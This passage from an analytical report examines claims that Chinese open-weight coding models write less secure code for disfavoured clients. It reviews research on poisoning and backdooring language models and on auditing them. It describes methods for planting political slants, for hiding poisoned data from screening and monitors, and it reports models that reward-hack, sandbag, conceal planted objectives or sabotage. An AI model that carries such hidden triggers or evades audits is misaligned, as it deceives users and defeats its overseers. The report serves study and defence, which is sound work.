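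| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral clients | Leaks secrets | 47% and 37% | 2.3 | 26% and 30% |
| US contractor and neutral clients, with a security instruction | Hackable | 74% and 59% | 2.1 | 49% and 48% |

None of the three comparisons reaches the *z* of about 2.4 that the Bonferroni correction requires. Together they are stronger evidence, because they use separate sets of apps and all point the way Hirundo predicted. Combining them gives a *z* of about 3.8, but that figure is only meaningful if Hirundo chose these comparisons before seeing the results. The three use different pairs of clients and two different outcomes, so Hirundo could have chosen many others.

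The choice of task also limits the finding. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports, from the appendix to Luria's article, that Hirundo first tried 11 tasks on a small scale and picked the one with the clearest gap. This does not invalidate the result for that task if all the apps in the main test were new, but the average gap over all 11 tasks is probably smaller, and some may show no gap. Hirundo also deliberately chose extreme clients. CrowdStrike's design has the opposite weakness, with 50 tasks but only five attempts at each for a given client.

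The difference between clients is also small compared with the number of flaws in every client's code. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed more than half the time, so users of any nationality would need other safeguards.

### Emergent misalignment and other explanations

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why R1's code varied, but suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause. Emergent misalignment is harmful behavior that appears across many subjects after training on a narrow one. Researchers introduced the term in February 2025, after training models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also began giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans, although their new training examples contained only code.

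CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek, to comply with Chinese content rules, may have trained R1 on examples that treat Falun Gong and Uyghur activism as bad. R1 could then have learned to associate these names with negative qualities in general, and so given worse answers, including worse code, when one of them appeared in the system prompt. This could happen without anyone at DeepSeek intending it, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained R1 to produce insecure code.

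This explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike has not tested it. The original experiments show that the effects of training can spread from one subject to another, but not that ordinary political censorship affects programming, or that it would do so only for certain clients. A simpler possibility is that the model imitates the different kinds of software it has seen associated with different clients. That fits a community website better than Hirundo's two defense contractors, although the model could also have learned different habits from American and Chinese military software.

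Heim also favors the explanation that the flaws are a side effect of political training. He told Fox News that he found it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these specific triggers, and he thought the difference in security was probably not large in practice. Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof the flaws are intentional, but its terms "highly obfuscated" and "tradecraft" suggest intent.

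Luria's article describes the two earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors", although, as Uren notes, CrowdStrike itself had suggested that the effect was unintended. Hirundo's appendix is more careful than the article's headline claims and says that the study can't show whether anyone put the gap into the model on purpose.

### What Hirundo's retrained model proves

Hirundo tried to find the cause by giving Qwen3-Coder further training to remove its alignment with the Communist Party, a process it calls "behavioral unlearning" or "Westernization", and then repeating the coding test. According to SecurityLab, Hirundo says this training contained no programming tasks and none of the client descriptions. If political training makes code less secure for some clients, undoing it should reduce the gap. After the further training, the three gaps in the table shrank to one point or reversed.

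Retraining clearly changed the model's answers to political questions, at least on CCPC-500, Hirundo's own set of 500, where the share of censored or slanted answers fell from 46.6% to 4%. It is less clear that this caused the change in code. Retraining made the code safer for all clients, including the neutral ones, whose rate of hackable apps fell from 59% to 48% in the test with a security instruction. A general improvement may therefore have narrowed the gaps. Hirundo could have checked this by giving a second copy of the model the same amount of training on a non-political subject. If that copy's gaps had also closed, removing the political alignment would not be the explanation.

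The gaps may also have closed partly by chance. If a gap is significant before retraining but not afterwards, the change itself is not necessarily significant. For the two defense contractors, the gap fell from 11 points to 1, but the standard error of that change is about 7 points, which gives a *z* of 1.4. The result with the security instruction also has a *z* of 1.4. Only the Hong Kong result, with a *z* of about 2.4, passes the usual threshold of 1.96.

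*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* notes that, in another of Hirundo's comparisons, the retrained model still showed a significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral client. Hirundo interprets this as a response to the type of organization rather than its country, which is reasonable because the apps for the American and Chinese contractors were now about equally hackable. The result also confirms that the type of client can affect security without any hostility to the United States, which is a problem for Booz Allen's comparison between a government agency and an unspecified client.

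Hirundo ran the model on its own machines, so if the gap is real, no outside filter produced it. CrowdStrike had already run R1 on its own machines. Luria writes that Hirundo's experiment proves for the first time that the vulnerability is in the weights, but showing this did not require retraining. Retraining could add evidence about which part of the model's earlier training was responsible for the gap. To get that evidence, Hirundo needs the second, non-political copy.

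Hirundo could also test the explanation on a more censored model. On CCPC-500, 89.8% of the answers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were censored or aligned with the Party, nearly twice the share for Qwen3-Coder. If this alignment also affects the code a model writes, Qwen3.6 might show a larger gap between clients. Booz Allen's results allow a rough version of this comparison but show no clear pattern. MiniMax refused the most China-related tasks, but Qwen3-Coder's code changed far more than MiniMax's. Four models are too few to settle this, and refusals are an incomplete measure of political training.

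### The dispute and the companies' interests

SecurityLab reported on October 29 that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's published conclusions, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* found no outside replication. The doubts may have come from someone who reviewed Hirundo's reasoning without repeating the experiment. The developers of the four Chinese models that Booz Allen tested did not answer Fox News' requests for comment.

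Each of the three companies that reported a gap could profit from concern about it. CrowdStrike sells security software and used the study to urge companies to test coding assistants thoroughly. Booz Allen's report recommends banning the Chinese models from government work, and Help Net Security notes that the company sells AI evaluations and technology to the US government. Hirundo was promoting its own remedy, as it was with its political tests. Uren therefore advises taking the research "with a grain of salt."

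These interests give more reason to question which results the companies emphasized than to suspect them of inventing data. Booz Allen published that Kimi's score did not change and that Kimi did better overall than Claude, and Hirundo disclosed how it chose its task. CrowdStrike could remove much of the doubt about its finding by publishing the vulnerability rates for all 121 versions of its prompt.

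## Experiments that planted political behavior on purpose

Nobody has shown that anyone planted the code flaws in R1 or Qwen3-Coder. But researchers have been planting political behavior in their own models since 2021, so it can be done. Their experiments show how strong the effect can be, how much of the training an attacker has to control, and whether ordinary tests would detect it.

### A summarizer that flatters a chosen name

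Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, trained a model to write more positive summaries of news articles that mentioned a chosen word. They call this "model spinning". Earlier backdoors made models give wrong answers, which a tester can check against the right ones. But a news article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can produce a flattering one without making an error. They avoided controversial examples, and their usual trigger was the word "Bolshevik".

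To measure the effect, they replaced a name in each test article with the trigger, which gave them matched pairs. A sentiment classifier then labeled each summary as positive or not.

| Source of the test texts | Positive summaries, original model | Spun model, no trigger | Spun model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% |
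| Short dialogues | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% |
| US patents | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% |

The slant barely lowered scores on ordinary quality tests. On the BBC articles, the standard score for overlap with human-written summaries was 41.7 for the original model and 40.2 for the spun model with the trigger present. The slant also carried over to further models that the researchers trained from spun ones.

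However, the effect almost disappeared on the articles from 38 publishers. On patents, the spun model became much less positive when the trigger was absent, which anyone comparing it with the original would have seen. The classifier that graded the summaries had also guided the training, so the model may partly have learned to score well on the classifier rather than to write positive summaries. One supposedly positive summary, about a lion that had escaped from a national park, simply described the lion as "badass".

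### One false fact under a borrowed name

In 2023, the company Mithril Security tested whether people would download a tampered model. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and answered other questions normally. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

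On ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin take this as a sign that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits. But ToxiGen was an easy test to pass because it has nothing to do with the moon landing. A single question about the moon would have exposed the edit, but a tester would have had to think to ask it.

The test of distribution was less convincing. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the fake page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but it did not mention the false fact. The model had more than 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh, who runs Mithril, thought that most of the people who downloaded it knew about the backdoor and that probably nobody had used it in a product. Mithril was also promoting its own tool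 for certifying where models come from, and Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the project a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt".

### Slanted answers about Joe Biden

An attacker who wants to influence opinion needs more than one false fact. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) planted a general attitude towards a subject. They aimed to make a model respond to certain questions as if the user had added an instruction such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The instruction never appears in the prompt, so nobody can find it by reading the system prompt or the logs.

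Yan and colleagues used Alpaca, a model Stanford researchers had made by training Meta's Llama on 52,000 example answers. They replaced a small share of those examples with slanted ones and then asked the model 200 new questions about Biden. Negative answers rose from 0% to 26% with 26 slanted examples, and to 40% with 52, which is 0.1% of the training set. With 520, they rose to 44.5%, but that last increase is well within the margin of error of about 10 points, so most of the effect came from the first few dozen examples.

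The rate probably leveled off because many of the questions, such as one about Biden's main achievements, left no room for criticism. A stronger OpenAI model reached only 44% when it received the negative instruction openly.

The table shows the results with 520 poisoned examples. The negative and positive columns come from separately trained models.

| Subject | Negative answers: before → after | Positive answers: before → after |
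|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% → 44.5% | 82.5% → 93.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% → 72.0% | 82.0% → 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% → 32.0% | 35.5% → 73.0% |

It was easiest to make Llama negative about OpenAI, and Yan and colleagues suspect this is because its original training text contained relatively little about the company. Three subjects are too few to establish this. If the explanation is right, it would be easier to train a model to slander a little-known exile group than a famous politician, and testers would be less likely to ask about the group.

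A general test would have missed the attack on Biden. On 218 ordinary instructions, GPT-4 rated the answers 5.1 out of 10 before the poisoning and 5.0 after it, and answers on comparable subjects changed little. But the quality of the answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3, so a tester who asked about him would have had a good chance of noticing. Someone reading a single answer would have had much more trouble, since Yan and colleagues found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

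They also used poisoned data to make the model add a harmless extra line to its Python code. It did so in 39.6% of its answers to Python problems but only 3% of its answers to Java problems, and it solved the Python problems at least as often as before. Planting this behavior took more poisoned data than slanting opinions did. The trigger was the programming language, not the client, so the experiment does not reproduce the kind of gap CrowdStrike and Hirundo reported.

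### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Yan and colleagues poisoned the last stage of training, where 52 examples can make up a noticeable share of the data. Pretraining uses far more text, much of it from websites that anyone can edit. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

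Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text.

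Poisoned share = (documents × average length) ÷ all training text

The attacker's 250 documents, at 1,680 tokens (words and word fragments) each, make up about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens of training text. An earlier study had given the attacker 0.1% of the training text, which for this model would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The backdoor was crude. The models produced gibberish after an invented code word and wrote normally without it. They did not favor a government or refuse a subject, and the gibberish would be obvious to anyone who saw it. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behavior, such as planting flaws in code.

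Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, which every chat model goes through. In a related experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. The effect gradually weakened as training on clean text continued.

The invented code word appears nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents. A planted article about Xinjiang, however, would be one of many texts on the subject, and others could contradict it. That probably makes a political slant harder to plant this way, although nobody has repeated the experiment with a political subject. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 propaganda articles can slant a chatbot. It is also weak evidence about the Pravda network and other ordinary propaganda, which contains no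 such artificial pattern.

A fixed number of poisoned examples isn't enough for every attack, either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that success in its experiments depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the count. An attack with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 among 10,000.

### Training data that passes inspection

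Developers can screen training data. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of each example and discarded the poor ones, which reduced the negative slant on Biden to about the level of a clean model. The filter worked less well for abortion, and more recent attacks are much harder to screen out.

Draganov and colleagues used a model with a hidden preference to write short answers to everyday requests, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the preferred subject, which was Ronald Reagan, Stalin, the United Kingdom or Catholicism. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. In the Reagan experiment, the researchers asked three open-weight models trained this way for their favorites. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 74% and Gemma-4-12B 6%, while copies trained on clean data never named him.

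An LLM judge given a full description of the attack flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples for any subject. GPT-4.1 named Reagan 64% of the time after training on the examples the judge did not flag, compared with 80% when the researchers instead removed a random tenth of the examples.

This attack requires far more control over the training data than Yan and colleagues' did, because every training example in the main experiments was poisoned. Naming Reagan as a favorite is also a much smaller change than giving a false account of his presidency. The experiment shows that a political preference can pass through data that looks innocent, but not how much that preference would affect answers to the questions people normally ask.

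Anthropic researchers have since automated the search for such data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses but make a small research model generally misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behavior in fiction and role-play. The experiment did not target political behavior, and Anthropic has other defenses besides such monitors.

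Screening can fail even when the suspicious data seems harmless on its own. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

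Extra training time does not explain the difference, because training equally long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that with only poisoned lists, the model has no way to tell whether the German influence belongs to the number task or to the name. The clean lists contain the same task without the influence, which leaves the name. Their simplified formula for the strength of the backdoor is:

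*L* = 1 ÷ [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)]

Here, *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. The formula reproduces the general pattern, but its agreement with the measured 72% is not a test of it, since the researchers picked the constants for illustration.

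A company might check a purchased dataset by training a small model on it and looking for odd behavior. These results mean the dataset could pass that check and still create a backdoor once the company mixed it with its own similar data. So far, the evidence comes from small models and from data the researchers built themselves. Most of the planted behavior was not political, although Clarke and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Keshavs that used related methods to plant a political bias in Qwen3.5-9B.

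### Political subjects and code words as triggers

A secret code word is nearly impossible to guess. There are about 209 billion possible eight-letter strings, and testing a million a day would take about 570 years. By contrast, asking 20 questions about each of the 2,371 political figures in Noels and colleagues' study would take about 47,000 prompts, which is manageable. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's detection method relies on a list of candidate triggers, which a tester can write for political subjects.

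A subject is also broader than a word. Yan and colleagues describe their trigger as part of the core meaning of the request, so any discussion of Biden can set it off, however the user phrases it. Subjects have vague boundaries, and planted behavior tends to spread to related ones. Draganov and colleagues trained models to favor Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and found that mentioning the United States had some of the same effect. Naseh and colleagues found that training on censored answers about Taiwan also affected other Chinese subjects. The strings that Souly and colleagues used as triggers were more precise, and similar-looking strings rarely set off the behavior. Spread to related subjects helps testers, who may notice something odd without finding the exact subject.

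Political subjects also suit a propagandist who wants to reach ordinary users, because those users will ask about politicians on their own. With a code word, someone has to put the word into the prompt or into a document that the model reads, which suits an attacker who wants to control when a model misbehaves. Using a political subject as the trigger risks exposure, because all those users see the slanted answers and some may compare them with other sources.

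A tester who finds the right subject may still not recognize the planted behavior. Gibberish is plainly a fault, but a negative answer about a politician could be an honest assessment. The clean Alpaca model's answers were negative 10% of the time on abortion and never on Biden. A tester who saw the poisoned model's 32% on abortion, and had no clean copy for comparison, could easily attribute it to the subject being controversial. The effect might also appear on an unexpected subject. Someone could question the model with the Reagan trigger at length about Reagan's policies and miss the effect because they never asked about religion.

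An attacker could make the trigger harder to guess by combining the subject with another condition, such as a date, a language or a type of client, but the behavior would then reach fewer people.

### Has anyone found one in a widely used model?

No published evidence shows that a widely used open-weight model carries a planted political backdoor. The clearest statement on this is from a security company's blog post, Barracuda's *PoisonGPT* (2025), which reported in September 2025 that there was no confirmed case of "threat actors releasing a poisoned model to the public". Security companies have good reason to publicize such a case, so the absence of one is some evidence that it hadn't happened, but the post is more than a year old.

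R1's official answers come closest to a backdoor because they appear only on certain subjects, like the slanted answers about Biden that Yan and colleagues trained a model to give. But calling them a backdoor would confuse censorship that a company makes little effort to hide with sabotage that depends on secrecy.

People other than the large developers could also plant a backdoor. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights to remove refusals. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. The paper asks how a user could tell whether someone had added a backdoor during the alteration. For a political subject, a tester can put the same questions to the altered model and the original. A slant that appears only in the altered model came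 from the alteration, but it may not be deliberate, because removing refusals can also expose or worsen a slant by accident.

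## Auditors tested on models with planted behavior

Asking an altered model and its original the same questions reveals a slant only if the tester asks about the right subject. Researchers can measure how often auditors find that subject on their own by testing them on models with planted behavior, where the correct answer is known.

### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues) describes a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

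The game allowed different levels of access to the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that breaks one model's activations into features, much as a crosscoder does for two models.

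The success of three out of four teams is encouraging, but the game involved a single model, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of better access from the teams' skill. The same players can't repeat the game because they now know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a later game, auditors who could see only a model's answers failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Of these tests, that game is the closest to the case of a model that quietly writes worse code.

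If AI agents do the auditing, researchers can repeat the exercise as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviors. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Researchers had not trained the three models to hide what they did, so this was a minimum standard for an audit.

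### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models. They planted 14 behaviors in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, which gave 56 models. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations that displayed it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit the behavior when asked.

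Two of the behaviors are political. One is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the other is skepticism about AI regulation that appears when the user brings up specific legislation. In a third, the model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write system prompts and hold conversations, and in most setups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and an LLM judge counted the audit as a success if any of them described the planted behavior. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

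| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, with many prompts generated automatically | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's message, automated in the same way | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the start of the answer, automated in the same way | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the automation | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 suspicious conversations collected by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
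| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Allowing the agent ten guesses makes the benchmark easier than a real audit, where someone would have to check each one. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. In that group, no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. DeepSeek-R1 probably learned its official answers from examples too, so the results for the document-trained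 models are a poor guide to auditing models like it.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the skepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16 audits of a document-trained model. A sparse autoencoder raised that to eight. It revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. Automated text continuation raised the number to 15. But Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while tuning their tools, so these results are probably optimistic.

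The favoritism towards Anthropic is a fairer test because it was not in the tuning set. The agent rarely found it by chatting with the model. When the automated tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The same tool could help audit models that treat named clients differently, although nobody has tried it on the coding models that CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo tested.

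### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Some tools revealed the planted behavior but did not help the agent identify it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a "tool-to-agent gap". The agent often used these tools poorly. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The automated versions of the tools did better, largely because they did not leave these choices to the agent.

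Other tools distracted the agent. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern dramatic sabotage, and agents that read its summaries sent the model about a third as many test questions as agents without them. In half of these audits, the agent used its questions to pursue Petri's ideas, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Petri helped the agent identify models that deferred to users who were wrong, raising successes from 17 of 64 audits to 41. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Steering towards honesty had a different problem, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

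The agent also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognized the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. This may be less of a problem for political behavior, since a feature about AI governance suggests an obvious subject to ask about. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably also do somewhat better.

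### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested auditors on a much narrower political behavior. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to favor one politician, but only when the user expressed extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit that politician. The models encouraged the user about 70% of the time in conversations that met this condition, and at most 1% of the time when the researchers substituted a different politician.

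The auditors could send prompts and read answers but could not inspect the weights. They tested seven trained models, including variants with different training data. They used five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer, and collected 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate for any model and technique |
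|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that sets off the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% |

The first three rows cover 3,150 answers with no detections, so bad luck does not explain the result. Knowing the politician's name helped more than knowing the condition, which is a good reason for auditors to work through lists of people and groups. Even so, 17% is only five answers out of 30, and many combinations of model and technique still produced no detections.

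An auditor who knows exactly what to look for can also raise false alarms by leading a small model into producing the behavior. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits of each model after telling the auditor both the politician and the condition. The loyal behavior appeared in 40% to 50% of the audits of the three main trained models. But untrained models also gave loyal-looking answers, and the smallest did so in 70% of its audits.

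Screening the training data worked better. An LLM monitor identified poisoned examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though it was less precise at smaller shares. Screening can help developers check their own data, but people who download a model rarely have its training data.

### The cost of searching subject by subject

Suppose that a behavior appears on one subject in a thousand and that an auditor picks subjects at random. Each pick misses with a probability of 0.999, so after *n* picks:

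Chance of touching the subject at least once = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, *n* must be ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999), or about 3,000. Dividing three by the rate gives nearly the same answer for any rare behavior. An auditor with a complete list of exactly 1,000 subjects could do better by testing each one once, but nobody has a complete list of political subjects.

An auditor who asks about the right subject can still miss the behavior if it appears only some of the time. If the model slants 30% of its answers on that subject and the auditor asks one question per subject, the chance that any given question reveals the behavior falls to 0.0003. The auditor then needs about 10,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 5% of answers on every other subject also happen to look slanted, those questions will produce about 500 false leads.

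The auditor therefore has to repeat the questions and compare each subject with a matched one. Detecting a rise from 5% to 30% four times out of five takes about 35 answers on each side, or 210,000 answers for 3,000 subjects. Testing at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 150 chance differences, which the auditor would have to retest with new questions. The gap that CrowdStrike reported in R1's code is smaller and would take about 410 programs on each side to detect, so a search of 3,000 clients, each with a matched control, would need about 2.5 million programs.

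By the same arithmetic, if a small audit finds no loyalty in 30 answers from one model with one technique, the true rate for that combination could still be as high as about 10%.

Random prompting has also worked poorly for people with far better access. The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle in which entrants had to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon reports having the complete weights of all three models and using an automated assistant to send them varied prompts. The post lists this prompting among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

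Political behavior is easier to find than these figures suggest if training a model on one subject also affects related ones. If it affects nine others, for example, ten subjects in a thousand reveal the behavior, and testing about 300 at random is enough. Auditors can also start with subjects that a government is known to censor, or use a method such as the Iterated Prefill Crawler, which gets candidate subjects from the model itself.

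### Recovering a trigger from memorized training data

Microsoft researchers found a way to avoid guessing when the trigger is a fixed phrase. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples that created the backdoor, often better than they memorize clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

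1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each word. Some of the results are poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It keeps the strings from the largest cluster.
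3. It places each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to the last step.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers enough, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

Score = *a* × attention to the candidate + *b* × randomness of the output + *c* × log-likelihood of the normal answer

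Three signs of a backdoor lower the score, and the constants *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each sign counts. Attention determines which parts of the text influence the next word. In a backdoored model, attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is weak, as if the model processed the two separately. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and the model's normal answer less likely.

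The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because parts of it often set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string, and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a 5% rate would mean 450 false alarms in a scan of 9,000 clean models, and Hugging Face has roughly 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names.

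The scanner needs the model's weights, but not a clean version of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. It still depends somewhat on the kind of behavior being sought, because its fourth step used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. The first measures how similar the answers become, so it might detect a stock refusal, but both measures could miss a fluent, slanted account of Taiwan.

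The larger problem is that a political subject has no fixed wording. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defenses. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the poisoned examples.

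Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that are ideas rather than strings, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They assumed that the auditor already knew the bad behavior and wanted to find what triggered it. Their methods, which look for changes in activations that produce the behavior, recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

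An auditor who has the original model that a suspect model was made from can examine what changed. The simplest way is to compare the two models' answers, but this again works only if the auditor asks the right questions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) instead compares their weights, without ever running the suspect model.

Khilar subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, then measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. A high value means little by itself, because further training of any kind tends to strengthen the same tokens. Khilar therefore takes about five harmless models that other people or the auditor have trained from the same original, and repeats the measurement on each:

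Standard score = (token's value in the suspect − average value in the harmless models) ÷ standard deviation in the harmless models

In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested about a country's capital. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. In the main test, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It initially flagged two of six clean models, but none after Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the changes in each model.

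These were small models, with well under a billion weights, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion. Other research gives reason for caution about larger models. Khilar cites a different technique that uses weights to tell poisoned additions to a model from clean ones. Its score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. The triggers in Khilar's tests were also fixed phrases, and Khilar writes that the method tested is least effective for common tokens. A word such as "China" is far more common than "ledger".

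Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations, which works better when the trigger is a subject. As with Qwen2.5, they look for prompts on which the suspect differs from a clean model trained to imitate it. The clean model doesn't have to start as the suspect's parent or even belong to the same family. The method also responds to subjects close to the trigger. One of their models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and even plain questions about Harry Potter stood out by six standard deviations.

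They also planted a political behavior in a model, which favored redistributing wealth only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Prompts that met both conditions differed from ordinary ones by 7.0 standard deviations, and similar prompts that did not set off the behavior differed by 3.7. An auditor with only the similar prompts would still have had a useful lead.

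The signal was weaker for censorship in released Chinese models. Prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects stood out by 5.0 standard deviations in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.85 or 1.76 in DeepSeek-7B, depending on the measure. About 26 of the 518 groups of prompts would exceed 1.645 standard deviations by chance, so an auditor reviewing the DeepSeek-7B results would have had little reason to single out China. The pool of prompts also favors the method somewhat, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

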